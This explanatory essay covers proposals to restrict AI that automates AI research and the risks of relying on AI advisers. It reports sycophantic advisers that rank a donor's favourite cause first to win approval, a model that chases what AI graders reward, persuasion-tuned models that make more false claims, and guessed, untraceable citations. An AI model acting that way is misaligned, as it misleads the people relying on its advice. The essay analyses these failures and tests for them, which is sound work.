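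Auditors would still have to decide which research makes AI more capable, and work on scientific judgment could go in either category. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest how to separate the two. They think stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

### Permission or punishment

MacAskill describes two ways to enforce his rule. Under the first, a company needs permission for any training run above the threshold. It gets permission if the authorities trust it and it accepts oversight and agrees not to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under the second, companies don't need permission, but they break the law if they train a model above the threshold that meaningfully improves this automation. He considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier.

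A medical institute might lose months waiting for permission to develop a model. Without a permission system, it could start at once, but its directors might face prosecution if the model proved unexpectedly good at AI research. Legislators could protect them by punishing only deliberate violations, though AI companies would then have a reason to describe their goals vaguely.

Punishment deters a company only if it expects to lose more than it gains from a violation. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a violation worth $2 billion, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion. A decisive lead over every rival could be worth more than any fine a company could pay, so the other penalties MacAskill proposes, prison and a ban on training further models, would matter more. He expects audits and whistleblowers to make detection likely. But punishing the company won't undo an intelligence explosion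 that the violation has already started.

American legislators and officials have proposed elements of both approaches. Congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). California's recommendations are closer to a permission system, since they call for independent checks throughout training and deployment. The main recommendations in the state's announcement all restrict or supervise AI, and none subsidises helpful capabilities.

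Governments could also require AI companies to get permission before training a model, and rely on punishment for everyone else. An AI company can immediately use a model that is better at AI research to develop its next one, whereas a medical institute has no next model. The institute could train its model without waiting, but would need permission before giving the weights to an AI company.

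## What can go wrong when people rely on AI for judgment

Donations or subsidies that pay for AI advice do good only if the advice helps people make better decisions. In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (Forethought, April 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden describe several ways this could fail. They want better AI tools for working out what is true, and want them soon, but worry that people will end up trusting the wrong ones.

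### When building the tools gets easy

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden write that by 2026 many useful tools could have run on existing AI models, but nobody had done the development work. Two years earlier, the main obstacle had been that the models weren't good enough. As AI does more of the development work, they expect other limits to matter more. One is compute, because automated research needs a lot of it. Another is adoption and trust, because a good tool is useless if the right people don't use it. A third is a shortage of ground truth, because developers need some way to tell whether a change has made a tool better.

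As AI makes programming cheaper, the human judgments needed to train and test a tool make up more of its cost. Suppose a tool for judging grant proposals needs $150,000 of programming and $50,000 of expert judgments. If AI cuts the programming cost to $1,500, the experts' share of the total rises from 25% to 97%. A developer will then be tempted to replace the experts with something cheaper, such as users' ratings or another AI's judgments.

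### An adviser that agrees with its donors

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call it "epistemic misalignment" when a powerful tool leads people away from the truth without their noticing. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working well once people optimise for it.

A hypothetical company sells donors an AI adviser that ranks child health, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare as causes. The company tests two versions. One weighs the evidence and puts the best cause first 70% of the time. The other always puts the donor's favourite first, which is the best cause 40% of the time. Donors approve of 90% of the reports that put their favourite first and 50% of the reports that don't, whether or not the report is right.

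| Version of the adviser | Puts the best cause first | Donors approve |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | 70% | 65% |
| Agrees with the donor | 40% | 90% |

The 65% approval rate is based on the assumption that the first version's mistakes are split equally between the two wrong causes. The first version would then back the donor's favourite 37% of the time, which gives 0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.5.

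If the company keeps whichever version donors rate higher, it will keep the worse one. Training that rewards high ratings could gradually produce the same result without anyone intending it. Donors won't correct the problem through experience, because they never see what the causes they passed over would have achieved.

Replacing the donors with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of one model. But Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden have a similar worry about AI systems that learn from other AI systems' judgments, since small errors might either shrink or grow along the way. If each new system corrects a share r of the errors it inherits and adds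 new errors to a share a of all judgments, the error rate settles at

a ÷ r.

If each AI system adds 2% new errors to those it inherits, the error rate settles at 4% when each system corrects half of the inherited errors, but at 40% when each corrects only a twentieth. Errors that all the systems share would be the hardest to correct.

### What happens when developers optimise for persuasion

There is good evidence that optimising AI to change people's minds can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with AI models about politics, across 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

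Offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. But the models became less accurate as they made more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

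Researchers estimated that an AI whose developer chose every setting for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. So a developer can make a model persuasive without making it less accurate, but may lose accuracy by measuring only persuasiveness. The company with the cause-ranking adviser would run this risk by rewarding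 reports for changing donors' minds. Its donors might get long reports full of evidence and take the amount of evidence as a sign of quality.

The participants were paid, and most people may not spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. The effect also faded, although 36% to 42% of it remained after a month in the one experiment that measured this. But the models date from before mid-2025, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since become more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

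### Models that guess

An adviser can also mislead people by guessing when it lacks a fact, as GiveWell found when its AI reviewer cited focus groups that nobody could trace. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions and defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered).

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of guessing, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an older set of questions, so OpenAI's models may be guessing less than they did.

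The model that answers the most questions correctly isn't necessarily the safest to rely on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model on the leaderboard at the time, but it also got about 22% wrong, giving it a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46. Judging from its figures, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. A foundation whose staff check every fact might prefer Claude, but one whose staff paste answers straight into grant memos should prefer Gemini. The test measures recall, so a model set up to look facts up should do better than these figures suggest.

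### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Wrong answers from AI do harm only if people act on them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Experiments have found that people both over-rely on AI, by accepting wrong advice, and under-rely on it, by rejecting correct advice.

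In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning questions on which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, but they didn't know that it gave the right answer to only about half the questions and confidently defended the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

People working alone answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it. When they did consult it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 points.

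Even so, this very unreliable chatbot helped slightly on average. If it is right on a share p of the questions, its users can expect to score

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p),

which is higher than 45.8 whenever p is above about 0.36. These are trick questions that most people get wrong, so the break-even point would be higher on work that people do well. An adviser is most dangerous on questions where it is worse than its users, especially if they can't tell which questions those are.

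In a later experiment by Shaw and Nave with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The bonus and feedback raised the share of wrong AI advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A foundation could pay its staff for accuracy, but it couldn't immediately tell them whether they had funded the right cause.

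*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the opposite mistake in an experiment where the AI was right in 75% of cases. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, and more than two-thirds of the time its advice had been correct. This left their final accuracy at about 64%, lower than if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

People and AI may not be much help to each other on difficult questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI got 76 of them wrong. Although these were the questions where the AI most needed correcting, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

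People reviewing court cases did better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant on cases where a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant made a recommendation on each legal requirement. Reviewers caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. It probably helped that they could check one definite requirement at a time. Donors using the cause-ranking adviser could likewise check a claim that a trial included 2,000 children, but not a claim that child health matters most.

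### Losing the ability to check

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also worry about epistemic dependency, in which people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to reason critically. This would make every other risk worse, because fewer people could recognize a bad tool.

To measure the loss, researchers have to separate it from ordinary differences between people. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect as

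performance without AI after a period of AI help − performance without AI if the person had never had that help.

A negative number means the help has made people worse. The same paper describes the evidence for this as nascent.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) estimated how using AI affects people's later work without it, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). One group solved practice problems with an AI that could give them the answers, and the other practised alone. Everyone then worked on three more problems without AI.

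| Task | Correct after practising with AI | Correct after practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result is probably too large because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak solvers with an AI were less likely to be excluded. In the second experiment, they used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap fell to 6 points.

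How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people who had practised alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once the help was gone, but their skill depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked.

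The sessions in Liu's experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately afterwards. The participants who had AI may have just missed some practice. That is a problem for a new employee learning to check charity calculations, but it isn't evidence that experts forget what they know.

Evidence on experts is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known case, in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients differed between the two periods, and some related measures didn't significantly decline. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding its faults, especially if they used the AI passively.

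When a foundation buys a finished forecast, its staff may also miss the benefits of making one. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that forecasting brings experts and decision-makers together to think carefully about the future, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

### Why a worse tool can stay in use

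People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others use. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden fear "trust lock-in", in which a tool gains undeserved trust early and keeps it after better tools arrive. Someone with an agenda could present a manipulative tool as neutral. They think the more likely case is a mediocre early tool whose commercial owner benefits if the tool praises itself and disparages its rivals.

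Suppose 100 foundations use an agreeable AI adviser when a better one appears. If 10% of the remaining users compare the two and switch each year, 59 foundations will still have the worse adviser after five years, compared with 3 if half do. The agreeable adviser makes comparison less likely by keeping its users happy, and a foundation that asks it whether to switch may get a biased answer.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden don't give a measured example of lock-in with such a tool, and the AI market gives some reason to doubt it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported on 28 October that Google's model was at the top of its index, and within three weeks models from Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed it. But a company can replace the model inside a product and keep the users, so lock-in could favour a company even if no model stays ahead for long.

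### Who owns the best tools

A company or government with better information than everyone else can use it to gain money or political influence, then use these to stay ahead. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call this "epistemic power concentration". It could start with a company that trades on AI forecasts and spends the profits on more compute. Competition can limit this advantage, though. The forecasting company Preseen soon had competitors for the profits that remained.

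In the persuasion experiments, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently. Hackenburg and colleagues predict a gain of only 3.2 points from using 100 times as much compute, so whoever knows the best training methods could have a considerable advantage. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to choose the most persuasive of several replies, which raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. If persuasion is this easy to achieve, no single owner will control it, but many more people will be able to misuse it.

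Forecasts can give their owners power too. Harford points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that nobody can be certain where a person will be tomorrow without forcing them to be there.

### Three tools with different ground truth

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden compare three uses of AI, and the danger changes with how well anyone can check the result.

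| Use of AI | What developers can check it against | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Events, once they happen | Small for short-range questions |
| Tracking misinformation | Evidence and expert judgment, which people may dispute | A tool keeps trust it doesn't deserve |
| Conceptual research | Mostly whether people find it convincing | Answers satisfy people without being true |

An AI forecaster builds up a public record, so users can abandon it if it does badly. This protection is weaker for forecasts decades ahead, because nobody can score them in time. A widely trusted forecast may also affect the outcome it predicts. For example, donors who read that a charity will probably close may stop giving to it, which could cause it to close. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think AI forecasters would have to be very widely trusted before this became a serious problem.

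Tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and knowledge of the subject, and responsible groups tend to have more of both. Once AI can build the tracking tools, the main requirement is compute, which irresponsible groups can buy just as easily. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore think it is more urgent to get good trackers into use early.

The greatest worry is about conceptual research. For instance, people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether an explanation clarifies a concept or is just satisfying. An AI system that learns from their reactions could become very good at satisfying them, and they might then adopt the system too readily.

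An AI adviser that ranks causes for donors predicts how many deaths a bednet programme will prevent, checks charities' claims, and decides how much a hen's suffering counts against a child's illness. Donors should trust these parts of its work to different degrees, but a single ranking doesn't show which part produced the result.

The stakes could be far higher than one donor's grants, since people might hand control of the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. Wei Dai sees the underlying problem as metaphilosophy, since nobody understands philosophical reasoning well enough to recognise when an AI is doing it badly. One reader who shares this view objected that partial remedies would leave a potentially catastrophic risk, and that AI company leaders might read the essay and think the problem was under control. The reply was that partial remedies could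 still improve the odds, and that solving metaphilosophy wouldn't be enough if people didn't care about doing philosophy well. Neither side claims to know how to be confident in an AI's philosophy, which is a good reason not to let an AI's philosophical argument settle an irreversible decision.

### Testing the remedies

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want tools whose workings outsiders can inspect, with an audit trail that can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. This would catch an AI adviser that tells donors what they want to hear. An auditor could give the adviser the same evidence many times, changing only which cause the donor says they favour. If its estimate of deaths prevented also changes, the auditor can tell that something is wrong without knowing which cause is best. The adviser's ranking of causes may reasonably change if the donor's values do.

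The test would miss an adviser that gives everyone the same wrong answer, perhaps because it overrates causes with a large published literature. Greater openness would not solve this, because there would still be no ground truth to check the answer against.

They also suggest that groups with good incentives but little money evaluate tools publicly instead of building them. Artificial Analysis's figures on guessing show how useful this can be, since a buyer can easily see the difference between 4% and 59%. Developers might respond by training on the published questions, so evaluators need to keep some questions private. Artificial Analysis's results show no sign of this yet. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on its public questions than on its private ones. Evaluating a cause-ranking adviser would be harder, because the evaluators would need their own answers.

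Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden make a related proposal, which is to have the tools built by organisations that serve the public good rather than profit, engagement or political influence. They admit that few of these can also afford the compute. A nonprofit that built the adviser and depended on its users' donations would also have nearly as much reason to please them as a company does. To avoid this, its income would have to come from other people, or at least not depend on its users' approval.

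Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also suggest collecting data now, including people's judgments about what wise decisions look like. But if those people are today's donors, an AI adviser trained on their judgments will copy their preferences. A foundation could avoid some of this by having staff write down what they expect from each grant and later record what happened.

These remedies do less to prevent over-reliance and loss of skill. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's advice before they decide. Staff at the child health foundation could stay in practice by estimating each programme's effect themselves, and only then see the AI's estimate and average the two. If both estimates are typically off by 10 points and their errors are unrelated, the average is off by about 7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps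 because both estimates relied on the same studies, the average is off by about 9.5.

### Adopt early or wait?

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend getting some tools into use before they are very good, so that people become familiar with them and developers learn what goes wrong. This seems to conflict with their fear of trust lock-in. They reply that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, so it isn't clear that earlier adoption makes a bad outcome more likely. They add that it might be bad if the people who worry about lock-in were the ones who held back.

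The argument for launching a tool early is convincing when a careless rival is about to launch. If there is a 60% chance that an untrustworthy tool takes the lead while careful developers wait, and a 30% chance that their own early tool turns out to be untrustworthy, they should launch. The argument is less convincing if nobody else would launch for years, because waiting would give people time to learn how to test such tools. It also assumes that careful developers can tell whether their tool is good. They can for short-range forecasting, but much less so for ranking causes, so the case for launching early is weaker for tools that rank causes.

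A foundation can adopt a tool early and still keep it easy to replace. It could store its records in a form that other tools can read, run a competing tool on the same proposals every year, and sign contracts that end unless it renews them. If all 100 foundations in the earlier example did this, each would compare the two advisers within a year, though they would still need a better measure than their own satisfaction to choose between the two.
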